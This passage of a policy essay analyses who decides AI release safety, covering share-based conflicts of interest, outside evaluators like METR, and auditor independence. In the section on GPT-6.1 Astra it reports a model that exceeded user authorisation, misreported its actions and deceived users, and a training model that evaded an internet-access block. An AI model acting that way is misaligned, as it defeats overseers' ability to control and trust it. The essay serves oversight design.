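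OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and it depends on other staff to prepare its evidence. If the board controlled the safety budget, it could settle the dispute over the Preparedness team by publishing how many people work on it.

### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company's safety staff had found that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

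Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had trained the model to give up less easily on difficult tasks, but Jain said that a more persistent model is also more likely to go beyond what the user authorised.

Jain's team evidently assessed the model, but it is not clear who decided to delay it. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to the company and the concerns to its researchers, but does not name the person who made the final decision. Under the 2025 framework, that person would have been the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated. Altman may have accepted Jain's recommendation without studying it, studied it and agreed, or reached the same conclusion first. The case would show that safety staff have real authority at OpenAI only if Altman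 wanted to release the model and could not.

Other facts would also help outsiders judge the decision:

- what score the model needed and what it got
- whether the Safety Advisory Group met, and what it recommended
- whether anyone senior argued for release
- who can approve a later version, and on what evidence

OpenAI had commercial reasons both to release Astra 6.1 and to hold it back. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models and that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. But businesses do not want a coding assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and the White House was due to host AI executives the next day. Jackson credits OpenAI with a good decision but thinks no private company should make it.

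Stopping a dangerous training run is more urgent than delaying a release. On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training got around a block on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI has not said who had the power to stop it or whether they were waiting for someone else's approval. Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the things that give subordinates real authority, because a superior has no time to investigate. That helps only if the person on duty knows he may act. A safety officer who can veto releases should therefore also be able to stop a run immediately, and to delegate that power to whoever is on duty at night.

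### The EU's rules for risk staff

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which divides responsibility for severe risks among several roles. The board, or one of its committees, oversees how the company manages these risks. Senior executives are responsible for managing the risks that arise from their work. At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the risk management process, and that person may not also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit has to assure the board that the process works.

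The code also tells companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include enough independence for staff to assess risks without bias, and no retaliation against workers who report severe risks to the authorities.

The ban on combining risk monitoring with research is the strictest of these provisions. A chief science officer would probably not qualify for the monitoring role, although Anthropic may have given that role to someone other than its Responsible Scaling Officer. The code's risk officer monitors and advises, but the executives responsible for the risk make the decisions, so a company could comply with the code and still let its chief executive overrule every objection. The code also does not require the board to appoint the officer.

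### Objections

**Blurred accountability.** When two people are responsible for a release, each may rely on the other to catch problems. Suppose a chief executive deciding alone misses 20% of unsafe models. If an equally careful officer also checks every model and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if each becomes less careful because the other is checking, and misses 45%, together they will miss about 20%, the same as the chief executive alone. Separate written conclusions, like those of a recusal committee, would make them less likely to rely on each other.

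A safety officer who gets blamed for a disaster but gets no credit for a useful release has a reason to object too often. If a release needs approval from both the chief executive and the officer, and each would independently hold back 10% of safe models by mistake, together they would hold back 19%. Delay also harms people whom a model could have helped.

Experience in banking suggests that a board may also be most likely to lose patience with a cautious officer while risks are building up. Aebi and colleagues point out that in a boom, a firm risk officer can leave a bank's shareholders with lower returns than rival banks offer, which is hard to explain to them. Protecting the officer from dismissal therefore makes sense, but it also makes an excessively cautious one harder to remove.

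The company could limit the harm from mistaken objections without weakening the veto much. The officer would have to state what evidence would change his mind, and the objection would lapse after, say, 60 days unless he renewed it with reasons. The safety committee could end it earlier by signing its own explanation for doing so.

A safety officer who has never built a product may have too little commercial knowledge and demand safeguards that make the product useless. This is a serious objection. For example, the persistence that caused GPT-6.1 Astra's problems is also what customers want from a model that works on its own. The usual reply is that whether a model is safe enough does not depend on how much money it would earn. That is true, but someone still has to know which safeguards are practical and what else they would break.

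There is little evidence from banks that more business experience would help. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more directors from the finance industry tended to have lower share returns in the crisis, though the link was significant in only two of their five main comparisons. Ellul and Yerramilli, by contrast, count a director with finance experience on the risk committee as a strength in their index. A company could avoid part of the problem by having the officer set the required test results before training ends and letting the product team decide how to meet them.

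## Whether anyone in a company that pays in shares can be financially disinterested

A safety officer with a veto can still gain or lose money by using it. Giving the officer no shares helps, but money can reach him in other ways:

- The company pays his salary and decides whether to renew his contract.
- If bonuses come out of profits, a delayed model shrinks his bonus along with everyone else's.
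- He may have shares from an earlier job at the company that have not vested yet, or expect an award when he leaves the post.
- His wife may own shares, and so may most of his friends.
- He will need another job one day, and the likely employers are AI companies and their investors.
- The people who run his tests may own shares even if he doesn't.

Companies offer shares as part of the pay for safety posts. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a salary of $555,000 plus equity. OpenAI's job listing, *Head of Preparedness*, included bonuses for eligible employees and "generous equity", but gave no figure for the equity.

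### Anthropic's staff and their $232 billion

The $232 billion that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold is an estimate at the offer price of $83. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) explains that it covers 1.77 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91 and more than a billion restricted stock units, and leaves out the seven founders. The options account for about $142 billion:

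1.77 billion × ($83 − $2.91) ≈ $142 billion

International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* gives two estimates of what employees' shares are worth. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimates that about 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each and 600 hold more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra counts only vested shares, assumes a lower valuation, and finds about 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million. Both estimates come from models, because the prospectus does not list individual holdings.

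On Hill's figures, a 5% fall in the share price would cost more than half the staff at least $500,000 each. That is more than a year's base salary for a staff software engineer at Anthropic, which is $320,000 to $405,000 according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). On Sacra's figures, the typical loss on vested shares would be closer to $50,000.

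An officer without shares would still depend on testers who own them. Twenty testers with average holdings would together own about $880 million, and would lose $44 million if their results delayed a release and the price fell 5%. Without lying, they could protect that money by stopping tests a day early or dismissing an ambiguous result as noise, and the officer would never hear about it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that stakes of this size could influence how the staff approach safety.

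Anthropic's leaders seem to worry about this too. Fore, citing Axios, reports that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that he had admitted he would not be happy. The question may put off some people who care only about money, but some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching, and a coach can supply the right answer. Even a sincere answer may not last, because a larger sum is much harder to give up. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, calculates that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million once they vest.

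### What it would cost to pay in cash

The company could pay its safety officer only in cash, with something extra for the shares he gives up. Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the price. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that the company had $23.7 billion of expense for stock units still to record in June 2026, on top of $2.9 billion that it would have recorded if it had already listed. Together that is roughly what the units were worth when Anthropic granted them:

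$26.6 billion ÷ 5,300 employees ≈ $5 million each

Most of the units vest over four years, so paying the same value in cash would cost about $1.25 million a year per person. The figure for a recent hire could be higher, since early employees received mostly options.

A senior officer would expect more. Chief financial officer Krishna Rao's 14 million options covered shares that Anthropic valued at $18.2 million when it granted them in 2024, or $4.55 million a year over four years. Adding OpenAI's advertised salary, and a quarter extra for the lost chance of a windfall:

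$555,000 + 1.25 × $4.55 million ≈ $6.2 million a year

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so it took in the officer's annual cost about every 50 minutes. Private companies tend to value their shares low for option grants, but even at three times the share price, the officer would cost less than three hours' revenue a year. Paying 50 testers $1.25 million each in place of shares would cost about eight hours' revenue.

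The company can afford to pay its chief safety officer in cash, but the officer may find that hard to accept. Rao's options are now worth more than $1.1 billion, and a safety officer who had taken cash instead would have had to watch a colleague grow that rich. The company can't promise to make up the difference, because his pay would then follow the share price and give him the same financial interest as a shareholder, so he has to accept a sum fixed in advance.

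That is a smaller sacrifice now than in 2024. Another 66-fold rise from a valuation of $1.5 trillion would make Anthropic worth about $99 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year.

### Selling, as US officials have to

Paying an officer in cash doesn't remove the conflict created by shares the officer already owns, and the US government has the same problem whenever it hires from business. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for an executive-branch official to knowingly take part in a particular matter that will affect his own financial interests. The section also covers the interests of his spouse, his minor children, any organisation he serves as a director or employee, and anyone with whom he is negotiating a job. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if he broke the law wilfully.

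Officials may ignore diversified funds and small holdings. In a matter that involves specific companies, they may ignore up to $15,000 of those companies' listed shares. The average Anthropic employee's $44 million is about 2,900 times that limit.

An official over the limit can recuse himself, ask for a waiver or sell. Selling can mean a large tax bill, which section 1043 of the US tax code lets him postpone. He gets a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics before he sells, puts the proceeds into Treasury bonds or a diversified fund within 60 days, and pays tax on the gain only when he sells the new investment. Henry Paulson sold about $500 million of Goldman Sachs shares under these rules when he became Treasury secretary in 2006. Two years later, in the financial crisis, he needed a waiver from his ethics commitments to deal with Goldman, because selling his shares had not ended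 his 32-year connection with the bank.

An Anthropic employee who becomes the company's safety officer gets no such relief. If he sold $10 million of shares that had cost him almost nothing, he would pay about $3.7 million in tax at the top federal and Californian rates. He would probably owe most of that eventually, so Anthropic could compensate him for paying early by covering the interest.

The limits on when staff can sell shares after the listing are a bigger obstacle. Someone promoted in December would still own at least half of his shares well into 2027, and he couldn't sell unvested shares at all. The company could exempt him from the lock-up and replace his unvested shares with a fixed sum of cash, paid from an escrow account on the dates the shares would have vested. It would have to set the sum on the day it appointed him, before he judged any model.

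Donating the shares is a poor substitute for selling them. Mint reports that Anthropic employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three for each one. An officer who pledged 100,000 shares would direct 400,000 to charity and might care more about the share price than before.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages someone's assets without telling him what the trust holds. But the owner knows what he put in, so under US ethics rules an official's original holdings still count as his until the trustee tells him that they have been sold or are worth less than $1,000. If the trustee keeps the Anthropic shares, the conflict of interest remains, and if the trustee must sell them on a timetable, the effect is the same as an ordinary sale, only slower.

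A company could also pay the officer in units of a broad index fund, vesting over four years so that he still has a reason to stay. Suppose he receives $10 million of a fund that has 2% of its money in Anthropic. A 5% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost him $10,000, compared with $500,000 if he held the same amount in Anthropic stock. But a frightening test result might also lower the share prices of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. If a third of the fund were in companies that depend on AI and their shares all fell 5%, he would lose about $167,000. A fund that leaves out technology companies would be better.

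### Auditors and the whole team

Section 208 covers one official and his household. The US rules for auditors fit a safety team better because they cover everyone who works on the audit, their superiors, the partners in the lead partner's office, and the spouses and dependants of all of them. None of these people may own any shares in the audited company, and there is no $15,000 exemption.

People still break the rule. In January 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission published an outside investigator's report that listed more than 8,000 violations at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Almost half the firm's partners had reported at least one. Many were probably oversights, but a frontier developer with a similar rule would need someone to compare its testers' declarations with their brokerage accounts.

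Audit firms also still earn their fees from the companies they examine, and the auditors in the experiments described earlier favoured the client even though they owned no stake in it.

### Single terms, secondments and the next job

An officer who serves a single fixed term cannot hope for another. The head of the GAO, the US audit office, for example, serves a single 15-year term. An AI company would want a shorter term, perhaps six years, with dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity. The officer would then start thinking about his next job around the fifth year. The company could pay him for two years after he leaves if he reports any job talks during his term, as section 208 in effect requires of officials.

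A company can easily keep the officer from receiving its own shares later by binding itself not to offer any. It is harder to keep the officer from joining a rival and receiving shares there, because California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are both based, voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

Secondment deals with several interests at once, because an outside organisation lends the officer, pays him and takes him back, so he has no company bonus and no contract to renew. But he can see only what the company permits, so the terms of access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, relied on Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed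 none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

METR may have ties of its own. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an auditor in their position would probably have to step aside. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats, without checking, a claim that METR's donors benefit from Anthropic shares. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. Dustin Moskovitz, the donor at the centre of the claim, says his family's Anthropic shares are in a foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Even if the claim were right, a METR employee's interest in Anthropic's share price would be tiny compared with that of a tester employed by Anthropic. METR also discloses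 more about its staff's friendships than most companies do.

### Reasons to let the officer keep shares

Under a ban on shares, a company would lose some of the few people who can judge a dangerous-capability test, since most of them have better-paid offers. It would lose fewer if it bought out their old shares at a fair price. It would also lose fewer now that newcomers can't expect share gains like those of 2024.

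Colleagues might also ignore an officer who loses nothing from a delay that costs them half a million dollars each, because people take bad news better from someone who shares the loss. But sharing the loss would give him a reason not to deliver the news. Cash pay would not have to make him look junior either, since $6.2 million is about a third of what Anthropic reported paying Dario Amodei in 2025.

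Pay rules cannot remove interests other than money. An officer who owns no shares may still believe that the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead of less careful rivals. He may also want to be the person who cleared a famous model, or not want to let his friends down. Anthropic selects people who believe in its mission, so this kind of bias is probably more common there than greed.

Belief can also push the other way. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, other researchers estimated the danger. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Someone with that estimate might veto every model without having any financial interest in doing so.

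### The researcher who left before his shares vested

Coxon's resignation is the best-known recent case of someone at a frontier developer acting against his own financial interest. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. If his award was about average and vested evenly, staying until then would have brought him roughly $600,000. He has said the money barely entered into the decision. He also accused OpenAI, his previous employer, in which he still owned shares.

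So shares do not bind everyone, but Coxon had far less to lose than a colleague who joined in 2022, and by resigning he gave up any say in Anthropic's decisions. If the people most willing to forgo the money are also the most likely to leave, those who stay to run the tests will on average care more about the money. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so his case is not evidence of how staff behave when a particular release is in question.

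Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is perhaps the more useful example. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger publicly said Coxon was right while still working there. Agreeing that the industry is dangerous differs from reporting, during launch week, that one's own company's model failed a test, but his statement suggests that at least some people with a stake will say things that could hurt the share price.

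### Disinterested enough

A company that pays in shares can make one officer about as disinterested as the US government expects its officials to be. Doing the same for everyone that officer relies on is harder, and no rule will remove every interest.

| Interest | How far a rule can remove it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Own shares and options | Completely | Sale, and fixed cash for unvested awards, before the first decision |
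| Spouse's and children's shares | Completely | The same ban |
| Bonus | Completely | No bonus |
| Renewal | Completely | A single term |
| Salary | Mostly | Pay for the whole term held in escrow |
| Next job | Partly | Paid waiting period, disclosure of job talks |
| Testers' shares | Partly | Cash pay for new staff, early sale for existing staff |
| Friends' and siblings' shares | Partly | Disclosure, and recusal in extreme cases |
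| Loyalty, ambition and belief | Hardly at all | A second reviewer with different leanings |

A rule also needs a threshold, since a ban on every indirect holding would exclude anyone with a pension. It could count someone as disinterested enough if a 20% move in the price of any frontier developer's shares would change his household's wealth by less than a week's pay. A move that large is plausible, given that Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day. For an officer paid $6.2 million a year, a week's pay is about $120,000. He would pass with the $10 million index fund, because a 20% fall would lose him $40,000 on its Anthropic shares, but fail with $1 million of Anthropic stock, on which he would lose $200,000.

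A tester paid $1.6 million in cash could hold up to about $155,000 of shares and still pass the same test. Most of Anthropic's current staff would fail it, by either Hill's or Sacra's figures. The company could start by applying the test to the few dozen people whose results decide whether a model crosses a threshold, and have an outside accountant check their accounts every year.

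## Moving the safety determination outside the company

People who don't work for a developer can judge its models without owning its shares or hoping for a promotion there, but their authority varies widely. Some only test a model and report what they find. Others certify whether the company meets a standard. A few can refuse permission, and the company has to obey.

### Testers, auditors and regulators

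In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since given six outside researchers the same access to its systems and safety practices as its employees. Evaluators with this access could learn of a worrying result on the day it arrives, but the access doesn't let them stop a release, which ordinary employees can't do either.

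President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September under which the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In principle, this goes further than testing, because an auditor has to say whether the controls work, while a tester can leave the company to draw its own conclusions. But the accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police".

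States can make audits compulsory. Illinois will require them every year from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. A legal duty is harder to drop than a pledge, but an annual audit mostly covers past conduct, and a developer may release several models between audits.

The Korea Times opinion piece suggests copying the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under that law, managers of listed US companies assess their own controls over financial reporting, and at many companies an independent auditor checks the assessment. An auditor of an AI company could similarly check that it monitored every training run it had promised to monitor. An audit of controls would not establish whether the company set its danger threshold in the right place, which is a much harder question.

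The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes closest to being able to issue a binding refusal. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and call on the company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion held for a full year, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion. But no company needs the office's approval before a release, so an order would normally come after the model was in use.

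| Arrangement | What outsiders do | If they object |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Test | The company decides |
| White House accord | Audit | No legal penalty |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Audit | Depends on how the state responds to a bad audit |
| EU AI Office | Test and give orders | Fines, and withdrawal from the EU market |

If one outside body can issue binding refusals to every developer, a chief executive can no longer argue that a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway. No internal remedy has this advantage, which is lost once a rival operates beyond that body's authority.

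### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI helps the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all its AI development. The threshold is also relevant to the company's two remaining promises to delay.

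In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about this kind of risk, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave an estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its September system card, the document it publishes on a model's tests, Anthropic found no sustained doubling caused by AI.

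METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, internal staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The public part of the analysis relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025 and found that it rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was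 confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Staff answering informal polls thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's speed is different from the company's. It also reports METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

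That estimate makes the conflict with the September system card smaller than the headlines suggested. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace with AI's contribution alone would be

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72 times the old one.

By these figures, progress had nearly doubled, but AI had not doubled it by itself, so METR and Anthropic could both be right. They also used different data. Infobae notes that a later system card, for the model Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. But the uncertainty is wide enough to change the answer, since the same calculation gives 2.4 at the top of METR's confidence interval.

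METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagrees more directly with the August report. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Publishing "less than two" when the company's own figures give 1.97 is not a lie, but investors and regulators would draw a different conclusion from "about two".

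Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain which findings depended on the redacted material. These terms were better than those for METR's earlier review of Anthropic's misalignment work, because Anthropic could have vetoed that review.

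The philosopher Toby Ord argues that one unusually large training run produced much of the jump, and that without it the pace was about 1.4 times the earlier pace. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were only the part of the evidence that Anthropic left in, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Both points are reasonable, and nobody outside METR and Anthropic can settle the matter. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team had some disagreements.

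METR had no say in Anthropic's response. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is again Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, according to NDTV, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Rodriguez then reported that Anthropic, in the latest filing for its stock market listing, acknowledged crossing the threshold and said only that it was evaluating the implications. Under the policy, Amodei and McCandlish decide what to do, and both hold founders' stakes.

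METR's work may still have mattered a good deal. Within weeks, Anthropic went from denying that it had crossed the threshold to admitting it in a securities filing, where misleading statements to investors can lead to lawsuits. But outsiders cannot tell how much METR's report contributed, because Anthropic also had newer models to consider.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too, most obviously when the company they examine chooses and pays them. METR takes no money from developers, but Anthropic chose to invite it and could invite someone else next time. Anthropic's interests in this case were mixed, because faster research worries regulators but may please investors.

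The Korea Times reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each plan to spend $1 billion over five years to expand independent AI assessment. Accenture also earns fees from helping businesses use Claude, so it has a financial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

The best evidence on how to reduce such conflicts comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Polluting plants there had to commission a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things:

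1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
3. Independent engineers went back to measure a random sample of the auditors' readings again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air). The engineers found that the true share was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some of them also audited plants under the old rules and kept giving those plants flattering readings, which suggests that the rules mattered more than the auditors' characters.

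Pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation at the plants with the new audits, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. They had a reason to, since the regulator could impose costly penalties, including closure. Honest audits of AI models would probably have less effect in a country where no regulator acts on them.

The experiment introduced its main changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. The engineers also had an easier task than an AI evaluator, because they could put an instrument in a chimney.

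### What AI evaluators would need

METR's list is a good starting point for deciding what evaluators should be able to see. A law could give them a right to that access, for models still in training as well as those about to launch, so that they wouldn't depend on an invitation. Because they are there every day, the six researchers at Anthropic might find problems that METR's scheduled interviews missed.

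Developers could pay a compulsory fee into a common pool, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use for training, and an independent body would assign the evaluators. Similarly, drug companies' fees already fund much of the FDA's review work, but the companies can't choose their reviewers or stop paying because they dislike a decision.

The $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture have promised would provide $400 million a year, enough to pay about 250 testers the $1.6 million in cash considered earlier. If the two companies gave the money to an independent body, it could start such a pool. Evaluators would still need the ban on shareholdings that applies to financial auditors, and a waiting period before they could work for a developer.

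There are so few developers and competent evaluators that random assignment would be less random than in Gujarat, and the same people would meet again every year or two, so repeat checks would matter more. A second team could rerun a random tenth of the tests on the same version of the model with the same computing budget. The assigning body could then stop using evaluators who repeatedly missed what the second team found.

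An evaluator should also be able to publish its conclusion without the company's consent. The company could ask for redactions, but an official with no stake in the company would rule on them within, say, two weeks. A regulator would always receive the full text. Only the assigning body, not the company, could end an evaluator's appointment, and it would have to state a reason, such as a leak or poor work. The evaluator's unfinished findings would go to its replacement.

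### Secrecy, expertise and speed

Anthropic has a serious argument for redacting METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints McCandlish's full statement, in which he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster and increase the danger. A safety-minded person with no shares in the company might agree. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and McCandlish calls the information commercially sensitive.

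Giving the full text to a regulator would answer much of this objection. The blog thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it. But officials can leak too, and governments have their own interests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Trump opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown. An official who answers to a president eager for faster progress might clear models that a worried founder would hold back. That is a reason to let either of them stop a release, and to never require a company to release a model because an official approved it.

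Expertise is harder to find than money. METR has some of the most experienced evaluators outside the companies, and two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers helped it throughout the 11 weeks, yet its understanding of what might slow Anthropic's progress still changed several times. With less help, an evaluator might have got the answer wrong, but that much help may lead it to see the evidence as the company does. A right to refuse is of little use to an outside evaluator who can't interpret the tests, as it is to a safety officer inside the company.

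The hardest problem with outside review may be its speed. METR published its view of the mid-July models on 5 November, about 16 weeks later. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training two newer models by then, one in August or September and another in September or October. A standard FDA drug review takes about ten months, longer than many AI models stay at the frontier.

Evaluators who work inside the company could start while a model is still in training and have much of the evidence ready before anyone proposes a release date. A law could then give them 30 days to reach a decision, with a longer period if they found something serious. If the release went ahead automatically once the time ran out, the company would gain by handing over its data slowly. The law should therefore pause the deadline whenever the evaluators are waiting for the company to respond.
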